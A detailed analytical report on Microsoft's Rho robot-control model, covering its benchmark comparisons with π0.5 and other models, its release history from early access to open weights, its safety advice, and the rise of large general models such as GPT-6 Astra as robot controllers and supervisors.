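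However, the Rho comparisons differed in several ways at once. The BusyBox tasks are much shorter than packing the toolbox. The 2,000 demonstrations covered six kinds of task, an average of about 330 each, roughly twice as many as for the toolbox. The difference in difficulty may have mattered as much as the difference in data. The rival models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, were also better prepared for the YAM Box because both had trained on related two-armed robots.

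The FR3 Duo results don't show a clear effect of the amount of data either. Rho's lead was about the same in stacking tumblers, with about 50 demonstrations of stacking, as in racking test tubes, with about 150. A better test would be to finetune both Rho and π0.5 on different numbers of demonstrations of one task, for example 50, 150, 500 and 2,000. The team ran this kind of experiment only to compare two versions of Rho.

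### Is Phi the reason?

None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the backbone. Rho differs from the other models in its VLM, action expert, pretraining data, movement format and, on the real robots, midtraining. Any of these differences could have produced its lead.

Midtraining is the most obvious explanation for Rho's lead. Before the FR3 Duo comparison, Rho had trained on about 280 hours of other tasks on that robot, and its rivals had not. In a separate plug-insertion experiment, Rho succeeded 18 times out of 30 without midtraining and 26 times with it. In the comparison with rivals, Rho's success rate at the same task was 20 percentage points higher than the better rival's. If Rho again succeeded about 26 times out of 30, that rival succeeded about 20 times, slightly more than Rho did without midtraining. The starting positions may have differed between the two experiments, and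 30 attempts are few, but these results give no sign that Rho would have led without its extra training on the robot.

The comparison is still fair for someone choosing a model to download, because the owner of an FR3 Duo can use Microsoft's midtrained version regardless of why it works. To isolate the effect of the backbone, the team would have had to train π0.5 on the same 280 hours of data.

RoboEval avoids this problem because no model was midtrained on it, and Rho's lead there shrinks to about six points. Choices outside the backbone can produce a gap of that size, so it doesn't require a better backbone. With only 15 per cent of the pretraining data, Rho's design scored 67.1 per cent, the same as π0.5, and reshaping the action expert changed the score by up to 5.6 points.

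The best evidence in Phi's favour is that the version of Rho with no robot pretraining scored 61.0 per cent on RoboEval. GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 also scored about 61 per cent, although both had been trained on large collections of robot data. Phi-Phy therefore seems to be at least a serviceable starting point. But the action expert may have contributed as much to the result, and another VLM attached to it might have done just as well.

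Chand and Villa Floran's results give another reason for caution. π0 and π0.5 have the same kind of backbone and action expert and differ mainly in how Physical Intelligence pretrained them. With 25 demonstrations on LIBERO-Spatial, π0 succeeded 35.8 per cent of the time and π0.5 succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time. That 39-point gap is wider than Rho's lead over the better rival on any physical task. Pretraining alone can evidently make this much difference to how quickly a model learns.

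Bagaria and colleagues did not try another backbone in place of Phi-Phy, or a smaller or larger Phi model. Even a decisive win by Rho therefore could not show that Phi was a better choice than PaliGemma or Qwen3-VL. That would require a controlled comparison like the one in *GroundingPI* (2026), which uses the same fixed-size action expert with every backbone.

The comparisons also provide little evidence about the value of a compact backbone. The better performer, Rho, has 5.22 billion parameters, while π0.5 has 3.62 billion by Chand and Villa Floran's count, although Rho may need only about 2.9 billion of its parameters to control a robot. No speeds have been published for any of the models in these tests, so it is unclear whether Rho's extra successes came with longer delays.

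### How much language the tests required

The team did not systematically test how well the model handles different requests phrased in different ways, which is where a language backbone should be most useful. Bagaria and colleagues call this an important question that earlier research on general-purpose robot models has also neglected.

A model could pass several of the tests with very little understanding of language. The model that moved the plug was trained only on that task, so it didn't have to tell one instruction from another. The tumbler model had learned two tasks, but it could tell which one to do from the camera images, which show whether the tumblers are already stacked. In RoboEval, a model can identify the task from the objects in view, such as a pot or a pair of valves.

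LIBERO-Goal depends more on the instruction, because its ten tasks include putting a bowl on the stove and putting the same bowl on a cabinet. Rho scored 97.6 per cent, slightly below the best rival's 98.0. But the tasks are the same in training and testing, so a model can learn to treat the ten instructions as labels without being able to interpret a new one.

BusyBox gives the best evidence that Rho uses its instructions. Each of the ten attempts at a kind of task came with a different instruction, such as flipping the bottom switch on with the left gripper or off with the right. Rho succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, so it must usually have matched the words for colours and positions to the right parts of the box and used the correct arm. π0.5 succeeded equally often, so the results give no reason to think that Phi was better at this than PaliGemma.

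In that test, Bagaria and colleagues varied the position and angle of the box and the settings of its controls. They also report no attempts on a box with its modules rearranged, which is the variation BusyBox was designed for. Rho may therefore rely on remembered positions, as the earlier models did.

Another direct test would be to change the instruction but not the scene. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) runs π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO with the original instruction, with a noun replaced, and with a random sentence. If a robot still does its usual task when given a random sentence, the instruction was not controlling it. This test would be easy to repeat with a version of Rho finetuned for LIBERO.

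The team also acknowledges that it tested Rho on a limited set of tasks and only three physical robots, and it restricts its claim that Rho is the strongest model to the rivals, training budgets and protocols in its tests. All of the comparisons used tasks the models had just been trained on, so they provide no evidence about tasks Rho has never practised.

### Tests by other groups

No independent test of Rho seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026), which measures whether robot models damage or disturb the objects they handle, includes Rho's rivals π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, but not Rho. This may be because the benchmark uses published models that already work in its simulators, whereas Microsoft released Rho as a general model and three versions for physical robots.

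Independent tests can also expose weaknesses that a developer's standard benchmark misses. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changes the simulated hardware while keeping the tasks the same. π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 98.4 to 75.2 per cent when the test moved a camera. Rho could have a similar weakness, since the Microsoft team kept the cameras in fixed positions throughout each physical comparison. Such a weakness would matter to a customer who builds the same robot with a slightly different camera mount.

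*RoboColosseum* (2026), published in November, tested five robot models in its first round, including all three of Rho's rivals but not Rho. It would be a natural place to compare Rho with other models. One part gives each model 100 demonstrations per task, close to the amount with which Rho did best, and tests it on 20 tasks across four kinds of robot. Each model makes 25 attempts per task, or 500 in total, more than three times as many as Rho made on the FR3 Duo.

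## From access by application to open weights, January to December 2026

In January 2026, an organisation that wanted to try Rho-alpha on its own robots had to fill in an online form to "express interest" in Microsoft's Research Early Access Program. Microsoft promised to offer the model later through its Foundry cloud service. In September, Microsoft put the weights of Rho on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

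### What early access involved

Microsoft published very few terms for the programme. It did not say how it would choose among applicants, what access would cost, or whether participants could publish their results. It also did not say whether they would receive the model's weights or send camera images to a copy on Microsoft's servers. With the weights, a robot's owner can measure the model's speed, retrain it and keep the images inside the building, whereas a hosted model may return only movements. Microsoft's long-term plan for "cloud-hosted" models suggests that participants would use a hosted copy, but doesn't confirm it.

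Microsoft seems to have named only one participant, Teradyne Robotics, the parent company of the robot maker Universal Robots. Bagaria and colleagues thank Teradyne for technical support with their experiments on Universal Robots' UR AI Trainer. Whether Microsoft also gave Teradyne a model to evaluate, and how well any such model worked, is not public.

It isn't certain that Teradyne joined because of Rho-alpha. In January, Microsoft called the scheme the "Rho-alpha Research Early Access Program", but the September acknowledgement omits the model's name, so the programme may cover other work too. Bagaria and colleagues also thank Scale AI, a data company, for recording demonstrations on the UR AI Trainer and helping to refine the collection method, but they do not describe it as a participant in the programme.

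### Did Foundry access follow?

In February, Microsoft was still promising on an Azure web page that Rho-alpha would be available through Foundry "at a future date". By June, it had added a link labelled "Try on Microsoft Foundry", which was still there in July, but it also described Rho-alpha on the page as an "early-access research model". The link might have opened a working model, but it could equally have led to a catalogue entry or another application form, so it is weak evidence that ordinary Foundry customers could run Rho-alpha.

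In the September report, Bagaria and colleagues direct users to Hugging Face for the models and GitHub for the code, and do not mention Foundry. Even if Foundry offered Rho-alpha by the summer, Microsoft did not announce Rho through it.

### How other developers released their models

Microsoft's January terms were fairly restrictive for the time. Physical Intelligence had already released the weights of π0 and π0.5, and NVIDIA had released those of GR00T N1. Google DeepMind's terms were closer to Microsoft's. In 2025 it gave only selected testers access to the Gemini Robotics models that control robots.

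A company can also open one model while holding back a newer one. Bagaria and colleagues compared Rho with π0.5 but not with π0.7, which Physical Intelligence described in April 2026. They most likely restricted the comparison to models with open weights.

Open weights were no longer unusual for a robot model by the time Microsoft released Rho. Xiaomi had released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 5 August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). On 22 September, Black Forest Labs released the weights and code for a 7-billion-parameter model built on a video generator. The company reports in *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) that the model has the highest success rate on a public leaderboard, RoboLab-120, and runs up to 3.95 times faster than the previous best open model.

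Microsoft had no settled industry practice to follow in releasing robot models. The newsletter topicqueue, in *Tencent and Qwen Trained Robot Policies Without Teleoperation*, reports that Tencent released a robot model, its training code and 2,163 hours of recordings from a collection of roughly 10,000 hours. Tencent used the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the Qwen3-VL models, limited access to the weights of its robot model to a pilot programme.

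### The case for choosing who gets the model

In January, Microsoft invited robot makers, integrators and end users to help shape its models and tools, writing that they have "unique insights" into where the technology could be useful. It was also tuning Rho-alpha for tasks of interest to itself and its partners. Microsoft did not say why it was withholding the weights. Safety, customer support and commercial control are reasonable guesses.

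The stated reason is a good one. A laboratory tends to test a robot with its own cameras and objects, and with operators who know the system well. A factory may have glare from a window, or parts that arrive in a slightly different tray every week. If Microsoft works with ten such sites, it can ask for recordings of the failures and find out what caused them. A developer may never hear about failures of a model that people download.

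Close support would also save participants work, because getting a VLA to run on a new robot usually takes considerable engineering effort. A small manufacturer that downloaded Rho-alpha without help could easily have set up a camera wrongly and concluded that the model was useless.

A robot's faulty movement can also injure someone nearby before anyone can check it. In a January clip, Rho-alpha still needed a person to guide a plug into its socket. eWeek's *Microsoft Debuts Rho-alpha Robotics Model for Next Phase of ‘Physical AI’* (2026) says the clip suggests that practical robots may need people to step in when something unusual happens. By selecting participants, Microsoft could have required trained supervisors and refused unsuitable sites. By hosting the model, it could also have withdrawn a faulty version from everyone at once, which is impossible after people have downloaded the weights.

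This argument was weaker in January 2026 than it would have been two years earlier, because a careless user who couldn't get Rho-alpha could download π0 or GR00T N1 instead. Restricting access could prevent accidents involving Microsoft's model but could do little to reduce the total risk from robot models.

Commercial control is the least public-spirited motive, but it isn't foolish. Robot data is expensive, and hosting the model would let Microsoft charge for use and stop competitors from building directly on the weights. A company that expects no return may also be less willing to pay for the next few hundred hours of recordings.

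### The case for letting anyone download it

Microsoft's own research shows how useful open weights are. Because π0's weights were open, Microsoft's researchers could test it on BusyBox and publish its failures without help from Physical Intelligence, which might have had little interest in publishing them. They later developed FlowDAgger largely on π0.5. Researchers outside the early access programme could not do comparable work with Rho-alpha.

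Independent tests are also more credible than a developer's own. Participants in an early access programme depend on the developer for continued access and may have agreed not to publish, but someone who has downloaded a model can publish unfavourable results without the developer's permission.

Open weights also let people use the model on robots its developer never considered. Robot hardware varies too much for any developer to support every robot. Microsoft prepared Rho for three robots, but the owner of another two-armed robot can start from the general model, Rho-base, and do the embodiment midtraining without Microsoft's involvement.

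That owner would need a substantial budget. For the FR3 Duo, Bagaria and colleagues ran 165,000 midtraining updates with 1,024 examples each. That is about 169 million examples, more than 50 times the 3.2 million used in a typical finetuning run for one FR3 task. The owner would also have to record a few hundred hours of demonstrations before midtraining. A small workshop with an unsupported robot would probably finetune Rho-base directly and accept a lower success rate.

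In September, Microsoft said it was releasing Rho to support reproducibility and further use in research and industry. It did not explain why it had moved away from access by application, so the reasons suggested here are guesses. Competition is the most plausible, since a customer who can download several good models has little incentive to apply for another. Microsoft may also have decided that it could earn money from the computing users need for training, whether or not they pay for the model.

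### What Microsoft released in September

The release includes four sets of weights: Rho-base and the midtrained versions for the YAM Box, the UR AI Trainer and the FR3 Duo. Bagaria and colleagues chose these robots to cover different kinds of user. The YAM Box is common in research laboratories, the UR AI Trainer is aimed at industrial work, and the FR3 Duo is used in both settings. The release also includes code for finetuning a model on a new task, training its latent policy on corrections, and evaluating it.

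Microsoft also provides the BusyBox demonstrations it used to finetune Rho on the YAM Box. They are short, so the whole set probably totals no more than about eight hours.

#### The licence

Bagaria and colleagues do not name a licence in the technical report. This matters to businesses because being able to download a model doesn't give them the right to sell a product based on it. Microsoft used the permissive MIT licence for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, the source of Rho's backbone, and for another of its robot models, *MuseVLA*. The same terms for Rho would fit that pattern, but neither model's licence automatically applies to Rho. The terms attached to the download determine whether Rho can be used commercially.

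#### What stayed closed

The largest omission from the release is the robot data. Microsoft used proprietary demonstrations for its three target robots, and the midtraining sets alone contain about 830 hours of physical recordings. The BusyBox data is about 1 per cent as large. Bagaria and colleagues list none of the proprietary recordings in the release. Tencent, by comparison, released about a fifth of its collection.

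Some of the missing material is much smaller. The team finetuned the models on only about 860 demonstrations for its comparisons on the FR3 Duo and the UR AI Trainer. It does not list these demonstrations among the released data, or the finetuned models among the released weights. Publishing them would have revealed little of commercial value and made the results much easier to check.

The list of released models also omits Phi-Phy in its original form. Rho-base contains a version of this backbone that robot pretraining has altered, but researchers can't directly compare it with the original to see how that training affected Phi-Phy's language ability.

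According to the detailed training recipe, midtraining for the FR3 Duo began from a version of Rho saved after the first epoch of pretraining. Bagaria and colleagues don't say whether this is the version they released as Rho-base. If it isn't, someone who repeats the midtraining from Rho-base could get a somewhat different result even with identical data.

### What outsiders can now check

An outside group doesn't need a robot to repeat Rho's RoboEval comparison with π0.5, because it can download both models and the tasks run in a simulator. It can also time Rho without a robot, on a computer it chooses, which would fill one of the most obvious gaps in Microsoft's report.

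BusyBox is the most repeatable of the physical comparisons with other models. A laboratory would need to print the box and set up a YAM Box with its arm bases about 59 centimetres apart and three depth cameras of the type Microsoft used (Rho uses only their colour images). The laboratory could then finetune Rho on the same demonstrations and check whether the model also gets 90 per cent. It could then rearrange the modules, a test that Microsoft did not report for Rho.

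Repeating the BusyBox comparison would not confirm Rho's lead on real robots, because Rho only tied with π0.5 there. Rho's clearest physical win came on the FR3 Duo, but outsiders would have to record their own demonstrations for that robot. They could still test whether Rho learns faster than π0.5 on similar tasks, which would be the more useful question for most users. But if their results differed from Microsoft's, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the models, the demonstrations or the robot setup.

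Open weights are least useful for judging whether Phi was a good choice of backbone. To test that properly, researchers would have to repeat the robot pretraining with another vision-language model, which would require many GPUs and Microsoft's proprietary data. They could run a smaller version on public recordings, but the results wouldn't show exactly how another backbone would have performed after training on Microsoft's data.

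### January's plans compared with September's release

Rho may not be the same model as Rho-alpha, so the differences in the table are not necessarily changes to a single model. They show which of the project's announced features had reached the public release by September.

| Announced in January for Rho-alpha | Released in September with Rho |
|---|---|
| Early access by application, then Foundry | Weights on Hugging Face and code on GitHub |
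| A technical description "in the coming months" | A detailed report on Rho, but none on Rho-alpha |
| Touch input | No touch input |
| Force sensing, in development | No force input |
| Evaluation on two-armed setups and humanoids | Results for three two-armed robots and no humanoids |
| Learning from people's corrections, as a goal | Code and results for learning from corrections |
| Tools for customers to adapt "cloud-hosted" models with their own data | Finetuning code for models that customers can download |

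Microsoft carried out its plan for adaptation fairly well. Users can train Rho on their own demonstrations and then improve it with corrections, without relying on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft largely failed to deliver the extra senses, which had been half the reason for calling Rho-alpha a "VLA+".

#### What happened to touch

The team worked on touch after January, or at least had done some work that it chose not to publish. In the list of contributions, Bagaria and colleagues write that Tess Hellebrekers tried several ways of adding touch to Rho "that aren't described in this report". Hellebrekers also set up touch-sensing hardware on the UR AI Trainer. The team doesn't say how these experiments turned out. They may not have improved the model, or the team may not have finished them in time.

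Bagaria and colleagues now describe touch as future work. They explain that researchers have been unable to collect much data because touch sensors have lacked common standards, had technical shortcomings and been rare on working robots. These problems already existed in January, when Microsoft presented touch as a feature of Rho-alpha. The team expects the situation to improve as more robots get humanlike hands, datasets such as FTP-1's become available, and simulators get better at generating touch data.

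There may also be a practical reason for leaving touch out of a public release. Rho is meant to be a common starting point for three robots, all of which the team tested with ordinary two-fingered grippers. A model that depended on a particular touch sensor would suit only owners who had fitted that sensor. Microsoft could have made touch optional, but then it would have had to train and test the model both with and without it.

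In the January video, Rho-alpha did the toolbox task with touch sensors. Rho attempted it without them in September and succeeded less than half the time. The September version also required the robot to fasten the latch, and Microsoft never published a success rate for the January version, so nobody outside the company can say whether touch had made the task easier.

#### Force and humanoids

Microsoft said even less about force sensing. In January it said efforts to add it were "underway", but Bagaria and colleagues don't list force among Rho's inputs or discuss it as a specific next step.

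In January, Microsoft described humanoids as evaluation platforms for Rho-alpha. But the September tests used only stationary pairs of arms, and nobody has shown that Rho works on a humanoid.

### Microsoft's safety advice

In one short paragraph of safety advice to Rho's users, Microsoft's Bagaria and colleagues warn that finetuning depends on demonstrations that represent the conditions the robot will meet. If people correct the robot while it works, they must do so promptly and consistently. If it learns by trial and error instead, the reward must be well designed and the robot must be able to explore safely. They also recommend limits on the workspace, safeguards suited to the robot, and an evaluation that each updated model must pass before deployment.

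In the team's own tests, an operator stayed within reach of the emergency stop during every attempt and ended the attempt if further movement could cause damage. Separate control software limited the movements of the joints and grippers and kept the arms within reachable positions. Other software stopped the robot if it lost its connection to the computer sending the commands.

The model's weights include none of these protections, so a person who downloads Rho and connects it to a different controller has to provide them again. Under an open release, Microsoft does not supervise users and has no way of finding out whether they have done so, which could lead to harm. An experienced robotics laboratory will probably have such safeguards already, but a hobbyist with two cheap arms may not.

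Users also need to decide which instructions a robot should accept. Rho generates an action chunk for whatever instruction it receives, with no built-in step for declining a dangerous request or clarifying an unclear one. Users who want such a check have to add it in a separate program between the person and the robot. Bagaria and colleagues do not discuss this in their advice.

The team does not report any injuries or test Rho with people sharing its workspace. A customer can therefore learn from the results how often the robot finished a job under supervision, but not whether it would be safe for someone to reach across the table while it was working.

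### Uptake and the future of the programme

By early December 2026, there was little public sign of anyone using Rho. The release seems to have attracted no significant news coverage. Rho-alpha had received more attention in January, although Microsoft released much less at that time.

Two or three months is a short time for robotics research. A laboratory that downloaded Rho in September would have had to connect it to a robot, record demonstrations, finetune the model and run perhaps a hundred attempts before publishing anything. Companies may also be testing Rho without announcing it. The lack of independent results is therefore poor evidence about the model's quality, but it means nearly everything known about Rho's performance still comes from Microsoft.

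Microsoft does not appear to have said whether the Research Early Access Program is still accepting applications. Bagaria and colleagues referred to Teradyne as a participant in September, which suggests that the programme continued after January. An organisation with one of the three supported robots no longer needs the programme to try Rho, but it might still apply to get Microsoft's help or a model that can use touch.

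## Large general models as robot controllers, autumn 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promoted the model for computer use, software engineering and science. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was astonishingly good, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that between attempts Astra reviewed camera footage of its work and adjusted the position and pressure of its strokes.

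The task suited the model because paper stays still and an arm can wait above it for as long as necessary. Even so, the demonstration was awkward for builders of compact robot models, because a far larger model moved an arm without further training. These builders accept a small backbone's limited knowledge in return for a model that is fast and trained to move arms.

### Issuing the movements directly

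*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest systematic test, which used RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for two arms. At each turn, Astra received three camera images, the state of the arms and a text record of the attempt so far. It replied with a target position, angle or opening for one or both grippers. Conventional software then planned the path and moved the arms, without any trained robot model. The software returned new images and the distance by which each gripper had missed its target.

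Across 2,100 attempts, Astra averaged a 22.5 per cent success rate, higher than any of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard. It held first place only briefly, according to Williams. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.9 per cent with the same software, so the ability was new. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of the specialised models, and π0.5, one of Rho's rivals.

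| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

Astra did best on tasks where the hard part was working out what to do. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60 per cent of attempts, while no specialised model reached 5 per cent. But it built a tower in only 2 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent for the best specialised model for that task. It never inserted a set of tubes, where the best result from a specialised model was 59 per cent. The comparison slightly favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised models did not have.

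Astra also does well on tasks that depend on remembering earlier events. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92 per cent, on *RoboMME*, a benchmark of such tasks. The best trained robot model on the leaderboard scored 61 per cent. Rho acts only on its current images, so it has no obvious way to do these tasks.

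Tests on physical robots show the same split between understanding and precision. Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, according to an earlier Huxiu article, *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The robotics company XDOF ran a harder set of 16 tasks, called Ember-0, repeating each task 30 times on six stations with YAM arms, the make used in one of Rho's three robots. Astra averaged 19.6 per cent, and two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2 per cent, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, a task no model had completed in 143 earlier attempts.

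GPT-6.2 Astra can also operate a simulated humanoid. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model had five practice runs per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in new scenes. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together put only five dishes in the rack. No model put any laundry in the washing machine.

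### Time and cost

Under Rho's pretraining settings, the robot requests new movements every 0.83 seconds. Huxiu reports that Astra takes 18.56 seconds to make a single decision, about 22 times as long. It also describes one attempt to put a pen in a holder that took four hours and cost $55. A BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part, enough time for about two Astra decisions.

*GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) puts the cost of a simple task at $0.94. Toloka, which sells training data, paid about $5 per attempt to have Astra control a two-armed robot that had to pick a named object from three and put it in the right container. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of those attempts. Toloka also had Astra write a conventional control program for the same robot. The program would have been much cheaper to run, but it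 succeeded only 30 per cent of the time and failed almost every time on oddly shaped objects such as clamps.

Five dollars is reasonable for a research trial but far too much for moving a single object in a warehouse. Prices and delays may fall quickly, though, so current figures are a weak basis for predicting what robots will use in a few years.

### A large model supervising a small one

Alternatively, a small VLA can move the arms while a large model plans and checks the VLA's work. Planning with a language model predates VLAs. In 2022, Google's SayCan used one to break a request, such as cleaning up a spill, into steps that other software carried out. Astra can also inspect the movements.

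Bagaria and colleagues write that VLAs can do significantly better with Astra as a "governor", citing a technical report by Su, Zheng and colleagues. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) gives the fullest figures for this arrangement. In its RoboDojo tests, π0.5 proposed 50 movements at a time. Astra either let the robot carry out the first one to fifteen or replaced them with a short correction of its own, then looked at the result. The table gives success rates, except in the last row, which gives scores out of 100 that include partial credit.

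| Simulated tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra supervising π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms (RoboDojo, ten tasks) | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| One arm, mostly picking and placing (RoboLab, ten tasks) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Arm on a moving base, household tasks (RoboCasa365, 15 tasks) | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| Hands with fingers, ten tasks (score) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

Supervision helped most when the task involved awkward contact and π0.5 had trained on it. In the RoboDojo tests, π0.5 produced 86 per cent of the robot's movements, so a few corrections made a large difference. On RoboLab, π0.5 had not trained on the tasks, and its proposals were seldom worth correcting.

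The RoboDojo gain is probably larger than a typical user would get. The Galbot team picked tasks because π0.5 had room to improve on them, and took π0.5's solo score from published results instead of rerunning it. The household result is even weaker evidence, since the difference between Astra alone and Astra with π0.5 could easily be chance. Supervision can also make performance worse. When the task was to set up a mug for coffee, π0.5 succeeded three times out of five alone and never when Astra supervised it.

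The small model also saves less computing than its share of the movements suggests. Over the 50 RoboDojo attempts, Astra processed 1.13 billion tokens when it worked alone and 625 million when it supervised. That is 45 per cent fewer, but still more than 12 million per attempt, because Astra has to check each proposal even if it changes nothing.

### Why the small model has to follow instructions

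A supervisor that corrects movements one by one has to step in constantly. It could step in less often by giving the small model a new instruction and letting it work for a while. For example, if a robot has picked up a plug the wrong way round, Astra could tell the small model to put the plug down and grip it from the other side. This works only if the small model follows the instruction. If it has learned to perform one task whenever it sees a plug, it will keep pushing the plug at the socket, and Astra will have to supply the movements itself.

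The household tests included this kind of instruction. Astra rewrote π0.5's instructions in 66 of 75 attempts, usually to set a smaller goal. On single-step tasks from π0.5's training, the two models together succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts, compared with 7 for Astra alone. On combinations of steps that were not in π0.5's training, they succeeded in 9 of 25, compared with 14 for Astra alone. Both differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with a small model being useful to a larger one only for requests the small model can already carry out. Toropov reports that Toloka has found it hard to teach a VLA to find an object by name.

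Nobody has published a test of Rho working under a model like Astra. Bagaria and colleagues list its performance in that role as an open question. They call finding out how well Rho follows language a crucial step towards answering it, because language is the interface between the two models. They also suggest changing the midtraining and finetuning recipes to suit the role.

The midtrained versions of Rho may follow a supervising model's instructions better than the finetuned ones. Their training data includes instructions for parts of tasks as well as whole tasks, which is roughly what such a model would send. Finetuning on a single job could easily teach Rho to ignore the wording of its instructions. An owner who wants Astra to direct Rho might therefore do better to finetune Rho on many short, separately labelled actions, though this is untested.

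If Astra handles the reasoning, the small model needs to connect short phrases to objects and movements, but it doesn't need to identify a healthy snack or add numbers. A compact language backbone may be good enough for that. The small model needs even less language ability if Astra only accepts or corrects movements, without rewriting instructions.

### Will large models take over?

OpenAI is betting that large general models will control robots. In November it disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to groups that work on its general models and products (Shao 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The company said this would speed up its robotics work, but it was also under pressure to cut costs, so the reorganisation is only partly evidence of what its researchers believe. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could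 plausibly handle both reasoning and movement.

The best argument for this view is the rate of improvement. OpenAI's models went from almost no success on RoboDojo to first place in one generation, then doubled their Ember-0 score in the next two months. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that an Astra agent scored 74.8 per cent on a simulated benchmark in an Nvidia study, against 51.0 per cent for specialised robot models.

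Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything. Shen told Williams that Astra is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also much too large to run on a robot, which would probably still need a small local model in case the connection failed. O'Shei also cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who says companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce.

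Faster computers would answer part of this objection, but perhaps not the part about physical skill. The Galbot team had Astra generate the body movements for a simulated humanoid crossing an obstacle course. They paused the simulation while Astra made each decision, so delay could not have caused a fall. Astra fell on the first attempt and barely moved on the next three. On the fifth it travelled 3.8 metres in 30 seconds of movement and stopped well short of the goal. That attempt took 250 decisions averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. A specialised system finished the course in 13 seconds.

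Astra also struggled to keep a cylinder turning in a robot hand. It usually held on to the cylinder but hardly turned it, and it matched the required angle in 0.5 per cent of time steps, compared with 77 per cent for a small program trained only for that task. Zhang and colleagues caution that failures like these may come from poor perception or a clumsy control interface as well as from missing physical knowledge. If so, some of them may disappear without changing how people train large models.

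For now, the evidence favours dividing the work between a large model and a small one on jobs that involve difficult contact, if someone has trained the small model for them. For slow, simple jobs with unfamiliar objects, a large model alone may already be the better choice, if the owner can afford it. Large models could also help small ones without controlling the robot. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate simulated environments and training data, which would ease the data shortage that led them to use pretrained backbones.

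### World-action models

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers expected to build robot models on systems like Sora, the company's video generator. OpenAI gave up that plan after Astra's success, but other developers are still pursuing it. A world-action model starts from a network that generates video and learns to predict future images and the robot's movements together.

Such a model starts with some knowledge of how objects move, which Rho has to learn from robot recordings. Video also gives it more to learn from, because its prediction of each frame can be checked against the real one. But it costs more to train and responds more slowly. A related design, the video-action model, avoids some of that delay by passing information from inside the video network to a small action decoder, and may not generate the future images at all.

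World-action models have no clear lead over VLAs in tests that include both. In the Galbot team's RoboLab trials, π0.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy each succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts, and the world-action model DreamZero succeeded in 17. On the RoboDojo leaderboard, OpenWAM-α averaged 11.9 per cent, well above π0.5 but below GalaxeaVLA's 14.9. These models differ in their training data and in many other ways, so the scores are weak evidence about which kind of backbone is better.

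Bagaria and colleagues envision moving future Rho models to video generators as the technology matures. Such a model might no longer contain Phi.
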